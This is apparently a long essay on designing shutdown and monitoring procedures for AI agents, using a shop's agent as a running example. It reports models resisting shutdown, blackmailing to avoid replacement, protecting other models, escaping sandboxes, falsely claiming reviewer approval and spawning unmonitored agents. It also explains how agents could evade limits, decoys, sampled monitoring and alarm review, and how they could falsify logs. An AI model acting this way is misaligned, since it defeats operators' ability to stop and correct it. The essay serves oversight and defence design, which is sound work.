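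The central question seems to be whether models resist shutdown only when it conflicts with their goals. The maths task can't answer this, because the only goal in it came from the prompt. Anthropic's blackmail experiment comes closer. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the system due to replace them had the same goals as they did. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the fictional company's interests, and distrust of the set-up. Removing the conflict of goals therefore ended the resistance in one staged case but not in this one.

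Thorstad thinks that Palisade's results are weak evidence about catastrophic cases because they come from a single task that involved no significant harm, and because most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. These are fair objections to an argument about human extinction. They matter less to someone who has to stop a shop's AI agent, since that agent will also be halfway through a harmless-looking job when the order comes.

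One use of the DeepMind result is to tell the agent in advance that a stop order outranks its task and how to carry the order out. But a clean record of 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that fails three times in a thousand on average would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also expect that resistance could return in a modified version of the task.

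### Models that protect other models

By 2026 researchers had begun testing how a model behaves when another model faces shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions.

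The same article reports that Google DeepMind saw scheming or sabotage for self-preservation drop to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing how important the goal was. The DeepMind team added that business users almost never write prompts that stress the goal this way. Song, whose team ran the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. Such language might explain Palisade's result, but it can't explain the result from Song's team, although other features of the staging might.

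This kind of interference would affect a different part of the shutdown procedure. A company may use one agent to monitor another, or to confirm that it has stopped. If the monitoring agent sometimes protects the other agent, the operators lose both the shutdown and their means of checking it.

### Whether models can tell that they are in a test

None of these experiments directly measures how well a model predicts its operators. Palisade's task includes a shutdown warning, so the model doesn't have to predict the shutdown. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the model had to infer from emails that a supervisor planned to switch it off at five o'clock, but the researchers had planted those emails.

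Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is the part of operator prediction with the most published figures. To recognise a test, a model has to infer what the people around it are doing and why. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

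Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower because it uses a stricter measure. It comes from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice the model makes. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap, because suspicion might make the model's choice better or worse.

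OpenAI reports the same trend but gives no comparable number. It says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 notes. Whatever the cause, this is a response to the operators' attention, and it leaves operators with less evidence when they decide whether to stop the system.

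### Suspicion can push behaviour either way

The escape-room runs suggest that a model may interfere with a shutdown because it mistakes it for a game. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model behaves well because it suspects a test and then behaves worse in real use. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether it is being tested or in real use.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's internet connection was real. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This incident was separate from the OpenAI hack that month.

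Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar but weaker results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Believing that a situation is simulated is a poor excuse if the model believes the same in real situations.

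An agent could make the same mistake during a real shutdown. An emergency stop is sudden and unusual, much like the warning in Palisade's task, so an agent that has read about such experiments may take the order for another experiment.

### Why no test gives a rate for real operation

A staged shutdown can show that a model is able to interfere and does so under certain instructions. Researchers can also use one to compare wordings of those instructions, which was the strongest part of both Palisade's and DeepMind's work. Estimating how often models would interfere in real operation would require knowing how often real shutdowns resemble the staged one. The researchers designed the maths task to put two instructions in conflict, rather than drawing it at random from the shutdowns that companies carry out.

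Figures on evaluation awareness measure how often a model's reasoning or internal states contain signs that it suspects a test. They don't measure whether it would resist a shutdown, but they affect how much evidence a clean test result provides. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 staged shutdowns without interfering, but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only 40 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that interfered in 7% of such runs would still complete all 40 without interfering about one time in twenty. So the 1,000 runs seemed to put the interference rate below 0.3%, but they only put it below about 7% when the model doesn't suspect a test, which is the case the operator cares about.

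This calculation is only an illustration, because the 96% comes from a different test and considering the possibility of an evaluation is weaker than believing that one is under way. The result may also be too favorable, since the model may have suspected an evaluation in some of the 40 runs without writing it down.

AISI researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of runs across all sandboxes. If refusals were as common in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. Because the researchers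 told the models to escape, the results measure ability, not how often a model would try unprompted.

### What a designer should assume

The most careful outside judgement of current risk comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that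 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says that nothing was redacted and none of its conclusions changed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar weak point. It judges severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed to be very unlikely, but considers it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The assurance therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, and part of the evidence for its absence comes from tests that the models may recognise.

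An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again for every new model, and some of these capabilities are growing fast. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing down any steps. Until recently, the hardest problem a model had solved this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one that would take about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can also work out more about its operators without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

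Monitoring will still catch a good deal, especially where the harmful course of action is long and complicated. Recent models can leave specified content out of their reasoning on request, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the sandbox tests, the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken monitoring, but they wrote about this openly in their reasoning.

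The company with the shop can reasonably assume that its agent will usually stop when told to, and that nobody knows how often it won't. The company should write the clear instruction, because this is easy to do and has worked in tests. But the rest of the procedure has to work even if the agent doesn't follow the instruction, or acts as if the engineer is only testing it.

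## Choosing what triggers a stop

If an agent might not obey a stop order, it helps to have a trigger that catches trouble early. The company with the shop could openly set a limit for its agent, such as 500 customer records an hour. It could plant a fake password and sound an alarm if the agent tries it. Or it could have someone review a random sample of what the agent does. An agent that understands these triggers can get around some more easily than others.

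### Limits that the system knows about

An agent that knows it will be stopped for taking 500 records an hour can take 499. The limit is still worth having, because at that rate a million records take 83 days, and someone may notice in the meantime. Anthropic similarly protects its models' weights by restricting how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to detect.

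An open limit works best when it applies to something the harm requires, such as moving the data, rather than to how suspicious an action looks, which an agent may be able to change while keeping the action. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of something similar, using reward hacks, in which a model in training exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Researchers took transcripts of hacks that their monitor reliably detected and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, the model lowered the detection rates, but never below the level at which Anthropic would treat the hack as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below that level.

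Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Even so, the gap between the two results is a good reason to keep a monitor's verdicts from the system it monitors.

Open limits also help the people who decide whether to stop a system. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began drawing up a list of triggers ranked by severity. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. With such a list, an on-call engineer doesn't have to work out from scratch whether an event is serious. Legal definitions of an incident similarly help people decide what to report to governments.

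### Decoys

Network defenders have used decoys for decades. A honeypot is a fake machine or service, and a honey token is a fake password, key or file placed among real ones. The token gives access to nothing, but anyone who tries it sets off an alarm. Because no employee has a reason to use it, this alarm is much more likely to be real than one from software that scores how unusual an action looks. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, wrote fake files about missile defence for an intruder to find. The intruder stayed connected to read them long enough for engineers to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany.

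A single line in OpenAI's technical report on the July incident announces "deception-based tripwires" for the company's research systems. The report doesn't give their number, form or location, which is sensible for a safeguard that relies on secrecy. The agents in that incident had tried credentials that nobody had issued to them, which is the behaviour a honey token is meant to catch.

Decoys may also slow an agent down. According to Tracebit, OpenAI recommended honey tokens at the Black Hat security conference because an agent can't be sure whether a credential it finds will work or raise an alarm. "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker," OpenAI said. Tracebit reports that its own research on AI agents supports this, but it sells decoys and so has an interest in the conclusion.

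An agent that expects decoys can leave alone every credential it wasn't given, which is what its operators want. Decoys stop working if the agent can tell them from real credentials. Suppose a server holds 20 credentials, 5 of them fake. An agent that can't recognise the fakes has a 25% chance of setting off the alarm if it tries one credential and a 60% chance if it tries three. An agent that recognises them can use the real ones without setting off the alarm, so its operators see no alarm, just as they would with a well-behaved agent. Models have been found to often suspect tests, which makes the absence of an alarm harder to interpret.

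Decoys can also test the monitors. Anthropic put models acting as monitors into situations that might lead them to overlook misbehaviour by another copy of the same model. It saw nothing concerning, but says the situations were probably not very realistic.

A decoy can't reveal harm that an agent does with access it is supposed to have. The shop's agent needs the customer records for its work, so the only way to find out whether it misuses them is to check what it does with them.

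### Random inspection and security games

Operators can't read everything a busy agent does, so they have to choose what to read, and a predictable choice is of little use. Security games are mathematical models of this problem. A defender commits to a schedule, and an attacker studies it and attacks wherever the gain is greatest.

Suppose one guard protects two equally valuable targets. If the guard always stands at the first, an informed attacker goes to the second and always succeeds. Alternating between them doesn't help, because the attacker learns the pattern. The best schedule is to choose a target each morning by tossing a fair coin, which limits the attacker to succeeding half the time, even with full knowledge of the method.

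If the targets differ in value, the guard should use a biased coin. Suppose the first target is worth 3 and the second 1. With a fair coin, the attacker always goes for the first, and the expected loss is 1.5. If the guard protects the first target three days in four, the targets become equally attractive and the expected loss falls to 0.75.

Los Angeles airport has used this kind of calculation on a larger scale. In 2008 Pita and colleagues described ARMOR, a program that the airport police had been using since August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and schedule dog patrols in the terminals. It weighted the random choices by the harm an attack at each place would do, and allowed for several types of attacker. Pita and colleagues calculated that its schedules did better than choosing among the options with equal probability. It is much harder to establish whether the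 schedules deterred anyone, because attacks on airports are so rare.

Random inspection loses the least effectiveness of any trigger when the system can predict its operators, provided the system can't see which actions are selected. Reviewers can ensure this by drawing their sample after the actions have taken place, but they then find any harm only after it has happened.

Random inspection is also much more likely to catch an agent that acts harmfully many times than one that takes a single decisive action. If reviewers read a random tenth of an agent's actions, they miss a single harmful action 90% of the time, but if there are ten, they miss all of them only 35% of the time.

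Anthropic argues that a misaligned model is unlikely to limit itself to one act. Suppose a model has many opportunities to attack, decides on each independently, and wants to attack exactly once. Even if it chooses the best possible probability of attacking at each opportunity, it attacks exactly once only about 37% of the time. Otherwise it never attacks (37%) or attacks at least twice (26%). Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to choose the best probability. The calculation offers limited reassurance, because a model using that probability would attack only once in 58% of the cases where it attacks at all. The calculation also wouldn't apply to a system that could coordinate its decisions across sessions.

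The sampling rates Anthropic reported in April differed widely by type of traffic. One of its monitors sampled 25% of the relevant traffic from the most common agent software, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and an additional 0.02% of all traffic. At 0.2%, an agent would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the monitor had an even chance of sampling at least one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In a security game, the defender would inspect such traffic more often because the potential losses there are larger. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

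Anthropic conceded in April that its coverage had gaps that a sufficiently aware AI system could in principle predict, and that its defences relied to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. Mythos Preview didn't name these weaknesses when researchers asked it to guess the most important ones, but Anthropic would have to repeat that test for each more capable model.

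Inspectors can also examine only what someone has recorded. The same blog post describes an agent at Anthropic that started other agents outside the monitoring system. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

### What false alarms do to an automatic stop

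Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The company's monitor detects 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. If every alarm shut down the whole service, the service would stop about every 86 seconds.

People could check each alarm before it triggers a stop, but at five minutes per alarm this would take 84 hours of work a day, or ten or eleven people on full shifts. Most of them would see no real case during a shift, and people in that position tend to stop looking carefully. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its employees showed little caution when approving Claude's commands, probably because the overwhelming majority of such reviews turn up nothing malicious. A system that can predict its operators could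 wait for this fatigue to set in, or even cause harmless alarms until someone raises the threshold.

Real searches can target even rarer events. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Anthropic found four such tests. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged 481,000 harmless transcripts, though each of the four tests may have produced many relevant transcripts.

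The share of sessions that are dangerous depends on what counts as dangerous. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them. If 2% of the million sessions were dangerous, the same monitor would raise 18,000 true alarms and 980 false ones, so 95% of alarms would be real. But Zhang's severe cases include agents that merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. A company should want to know about these cases, but it can't shut down its service 18,000 times a day in response.

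An automatic stop is therefore easiest to justify when it is small and easy to undo. If the monitor pauses only the session it has flagged, a thousand false alarms interrupt 0.1% of the day's sessions, a nuisance many companies could tolerate. An automatic stop for the entire service needs a trigger that harmless sessions almost never set off, and a honey token comes much closer to this than a general monitor.

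A second check can also remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first, and the company stops the service only when both raise an alarm, about 8 true alarms and 1 false one remain per day, but the company misses 2 dangerous sessions a day instead of 1. These figures assume that the two checks' errors are independent. Two monitors built on the same model will probably be wrong about many of the same sessions, and a deception that works on one may well work on the other.

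### How much planted misbehaviour a monitor catches

The 90% detection rate in the example is close to what Anthropic found in February, when it tested the monitor for its coding agents on planted attacks. In April it published results for a newer monitor and included harder attacks, some of them by a METR staff member who had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system.

| Planted misbehaviour | How much the monitor flagged |
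| --- | --- |
| February: 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% |
| February: 37 simple attack transcripts from AISI | 100% |
| February: 46 attack transcripts from outside researchers | 98% |
| February: 5 real transcripts edited to contain an attack | 5 of 5 |
| April: synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| April: 5 transcripts from an internal attack exercise | 5 of 5 |
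| April: medium-effort attack strategies from METR's exercise | 7.5 of 10 |
| April: the best human strategy from METR's exercise | about 0% |

The last row matters most for operators of a system that can predict them. An informed attacker uses the strategy that works rather than picking one at random, just as it goes to the unguarded target. Anthropic's best guess was that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably exploit such weaknesses. In METR's exercise, the monitor caught 14 of the 15 attacks that models had devised, even though the models had received varying amounts of detail about the best strategy.

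A flag also may not reach a human reviewer. The February monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

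Anthropic's April report describes a small test of this. The monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic, and a second stage discarded 95% of those flags. When Anthropic hid the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day's traffic, four were still flagged after both stages. With only five transcripts, the true detection rate could be from about 30% to nearly 100%. The second stage also discarded the monitor's flags on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs.

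Axios reports a much less favourable result from Anthropic for 40 specially designed attacks, where the monitoring had ten chances to catch each one. It missed 20 of them every time and caught eight every time, so it must have caught the other twelve in between one and nine of the ten trials. The chance of catching an attack in a single trial was between 23% and 47%, lower than the 50% that Axios gives as the share of malicious behaviour caught. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so this isn't an estimate for misbehaviour in general. But operators should expect difficult attacks from a system that knows how they monitor it.

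Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that for eleven months left traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors without filters against biological misuse. The same setting turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing looked wrong. OpenAI plans to add automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, which could reveal such a gap.

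### Independent confirmation

A second source of evidence can expose a false alarm, as it did in the US nuclear warning system on 9 November 1979. Screens at several command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack, but officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches. The screens agreed with one another only because they were all receiving data from a test scenario that had got into the live system.

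The check took about six minutes. During that time, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the command plane without the president on board. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about thirty minutes to arrive, so the check used about a fifth of the time available for a response.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles twice within a few days. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed no missiles, so officers called off the alert.

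Stanislav Petrov had less evidence when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983. Ground radar could confirm an attack only later in the missiles' flight. Petrov reported a false alarm anyway, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. He later told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened. His reasoning worked for an accidental false alarm, but an enemy who knew about it could have begun a real attack with only five missiles.

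In all three nuclear cases, waiting for confirmation delayed an act that nobody could have reversed, but when operators wait to stop an AI agent, it keeps working. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A pause is usually easy to reverse, so operators can pause the agent before they confirm the alarm. Under OpenAI's newer rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If even a pause would do serious damage, operators can restrict the agent's access while they check.

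The other difference is that an agent might tamper with the evidence used to check an alarm, whereas a faulty chip doesn't tamper with the radar stations. Rein notes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers and leave plenty of evidence. But he recommends treating an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record them, which he considers critical to security. For the shop, a second source could be the cloud provider's own record of network traffic, as long as the agent can't edit it. If that record shows a large transfer that is missing from the agent's log, the engineer has her confirmation and a good reason not to wait for more.

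## Deciding who may order a stop

The shop's engineer now has her confirmation, but she may lack the authority to act on it. If company rules require her manager's approval, the agent will keep sending customer records while she tries to wake him. Lawmakers have asked for AI kill switches without settling who may order a stop. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified.

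Security organisations often use compartmentalised decision making, in which each person holds only part of the authority or information needed for a decision. One of its main purposes is to protect against insiders, people who already have legitimate access to what the organisation is guarding.

### The agent as an insider

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which organisations misjudged their own staff, as a warning to managers of nuclear sites. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, an insider either took the material or helped someone else take it. Bunn and Sagan argue that nuclear engineers are used to protecting against accidents and natural disasters, which don't react to the protection as insiders do. Insiders are also well placed to learn the procedures and their weaknesses.

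The main example is Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst convicted of espionage in 2001, who worked in the part of the bureau that hunted spies. He could search the FBI's internal database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. He also changed how he dealt with his Russian contacts when he felt close to being caught. The shop's agent is in a similar position if it can read the company's incident tickets, because it can learn from the engineer's first note about the strange transfer that she has noticed it.

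Bunn came across another case while visiting a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s. Anyone walking to the vault, which held weapons-grade material, had to pass two radiation monitors. On Thursdays, work in the building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive monitor, so the staff switched it off for the day. Every insider knew this and could have planned a theft for a Thursday. Similarly, nobody at the shop has ever shut the servers down in December, so an AI system that knew this could expect to keep running whatever it did that month.

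Much of the advice on insiders concerns human motives and doesn't obviously carry over to a model. For example, Bunn and Sagan recommend treating employees well, partly because in one study 92% of IT sabotage cases followed a dismissal, a dispute or some other bad event at work. The advice that does carry over is to assume insiders know the security measures and to plan for several insiders acting together. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, although conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. A company that runs several copies of one model has even more reason to plan for groups, since whatever leads one copy to interfere with a shutdown may lead the others to do the same.

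### Dividing duties and information

Separation of duties means giving different parts of a sensitive task to different people. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* quotes an example from the US government's standard list of security controls: staff who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit records. At the shop, the engineer who issues the agent's passwords would not also keep the log of how the agent uses them. Similarly, if the agent that does the work also writes the incident summary, the engineer is relying on an account from the system that may have caused the incident.

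Dual authorisation is stricter, because a command takes effect only after two authorised people approve it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to consider rotating this duty so that the same two people have less opportunity to collude. Rotation should also make it harder for an agent to predict whom it would have to influence, as long as it can't read the rota.

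A 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland shows the limits of dual authorisation. The Northern Bank's vault could be opened only by two managers working together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both men to help, and left with £26 million. Requiring a second manager protects against one who turns dishonest, but here the same threat worked on both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception defeats several safeguards at once.

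Need-to-know is the rule that people receive only the information their work requires. Operators planning a shutdown can apply it to the agent, which rarely needs the on-call rota or access to the channel where staff discuss whether to stop it. NIST's catalogue contains a stricter control for information such as filtering rules and cryptographic keys. It allows access only while the system is in a secure, non-operating state, such as during maintenance. Operators can withhold this information and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, under which the procedure should work even if the agent learns it.

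Need-to-know rules can do harm when they limit what the people deciding on a stop tell each other. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. A counterterrorism task force in San Diego had found emails between him and a foreign terrorist and wanted an investigation, but the Washington task force had jurisdiction and gave the case a lower priority. Each office believed the other was monitoring his later emails, but neither was. The Washington office checked only his formal evaluations, which were all positive. Nobody there interviewed him, spoke to his colleagues or looked at the more detailed files at his base.

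The people who decide on a shutdown should therefore use separate sources of information but share what they find. One person could work from the agent's log and another from the cloud provider's record of network traffic, but each has to know what the other is checking, or they may end up like the two task forces.

### When more guards bring less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure. An additional guard might be working with the attackers, and in one database guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Guards may also put in less effort because they rely on their colleagues, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organisation that feels well protected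 may also take more risks.

Bunn and Sagan also see shirking in the Fort Hood case. Officers at Hasan's previous post knew he would soon move to Fort Hood, and that they would never have to deal with him again if they raised no objection.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined a simple model from Sagan's article. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two of them stop an attack 84% of the time, three 83%, five 56% and six 0%.

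Bunn agreed that guards affect each other's performance, but pointed out that no public data showed how strongly. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there. Larger teams also have advantages that Sagan's model leaves out, such as having enough people for two to be present at every critical task.

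In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's ideas and found support for two of them. Common-cause failures could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking both wasted effort and made those failures worse. These results describe a model and may not hold for real guards.

A manager who knows that two colleagues will also look at an alarm may well read it less carefully. The harm depends on the voting rule. If any one of them can stop the agent alone, a careless one can't block the others, but if all three have to agree, one careless or compromised person can keep the agent running.

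### Turning the two-person rule around

The best-known form of dual authorisation protects nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's 2013 instruction, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, is meant to prevent anyone working alone from making an error with a weapon or acting on it without permission. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that in American missile silos, two people have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

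An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. In the United States, only the president has the authority. The two-person rule divides the ability between two people, which makes it less likely that the weapons will be used without the president's order. Similarly, a company's rules may give the night engineer the authority to stop an AI agent, but she doesn't have the ability if the password she needs is in her manager's safe.

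According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict between these requirements the "always/never" dilemma (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). The two-person rule helps with "never" because one rogue officer can't launch alone, but it makes "always" harder because an authorised launch fails if either officer is dead, unreachable or unwilling. If each officer would independently carry out a valid order 95% of the time, both would do so only about 90% of the time.

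Requiring two people to launch a nuclear weapon usually improves safety, because a silo stays safe if nobody turns a key. Requiring two people to stop an AI agent would reverse the rule's effect, because an agent that is leaking customer records does more harm the longer nobody acts. Either person could block the stop, so an agent trying to keep itself running would only have to delay or persuade one of them.

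A two-person rule is meant to prevent any one person from bringing about a dangerous state. When an AI agent is under suspicion, the dangerous state is its continued operation. One person should therefore be able to stop the agent, while overruling the stop or restarting the agent should take two people. ISO's rules for emergency stop buttons already let one person stop a machine.

Existing two-person rules also make exceptions for emergencies. The Air Force instruction allows people to break its rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response. Under an older version of NIST's control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations do not require two approvals in such cases. NIST also describes an override that lets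 people in specified roles bypass access controls under defined conditions, with a record kept for later review.

Giving the night engineer standing permission to stop the agent resembles what nuclear planners call pre-delegation. A chapter from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes pre-delegation as authorising military action in advance, without knowing exactly when or how anyone will use the authority. Leaders would much prefer not to do this with nuclear weapons, but it is far easier to accept for a stop that the company can reverse the next morning.

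The arrangement also suits a small company. Bunn notes that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and the shop has only one engineer on duty at night. Requiring two people to stop the agent would mean nobody could stop it until morning, while requiring two to restart it means a mistaken stop costs the shop a night's sales.

However, shutdown has its own always/never dilemma, because some stops are dangerous. If a hospital depends on an AI system to dispatch ambulances, one careless or malicious employee could do serious harm by switching it off. The case for letting one person act alone is strongest for a pause or a restriction of access, and gets weaker the more damage the stop would do.

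### What the voting rule does to errors

Suppose three people review each serious alarm. Each misses a needed stop 10% of the time and orders an unneeded one 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can stop the agent, a needed stop is missed only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. But any of the three can also order an unneeded stop, so the rate of unneeded stops rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

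If two of the three people have to agree, a needed stop fails when at least two of them miss it. The chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation gives 0.03% for false stops. The last column of the table shows the results when a false report also misleads all three people in 5% of the cases where a stop is needed.

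| Who can order the stop | Missed stops | False stops | Missed stops with the shared false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single decider | 10% | 1% | 14.5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% | 5.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 7.7% |
| All three together | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 30.7% |

Without the false report, letting any one of the three order a stop makes a missed stop 28 times less likely than requiring two. Whether this is worth the additional false stops depends on how many alarms are real. If 10 of 1,000 alarms are real, the one-person rule prevents an average of 0.27 missed stops and causes about 29 more false ones, so it is worth using only if a missed stop costs more than about 108 times as much as a false one. If half the alarms are real, a missed stop has to cost only slightly more than a false one. A leak of every customer's data might well cost the shop 108 times as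 much as a short pause, but perhaps not 108 times as much as a night offline in December.

If a shared false report misleads every decider in 5% of cases, the rate of missed stops under the one-person rule rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, which is the 5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%. Adding more deciders who read the same report can't bring the rate below 5%. An agent could create this situation by falsifying its log, so an agent that understands its operators may not need to influence them one by one.

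Giving one of the three people a separate source of information helps much more, but only if she can order a stop alone. Suppose she reads the cloud provider's record, which the agent can't edit, so the false report can mislead only her two colleagues. If she can order a stop alone, missed stops fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. If two people have to agree, the rate stays at 7.7%, because she is outvoted whenever the report misleads both of her colleagues.

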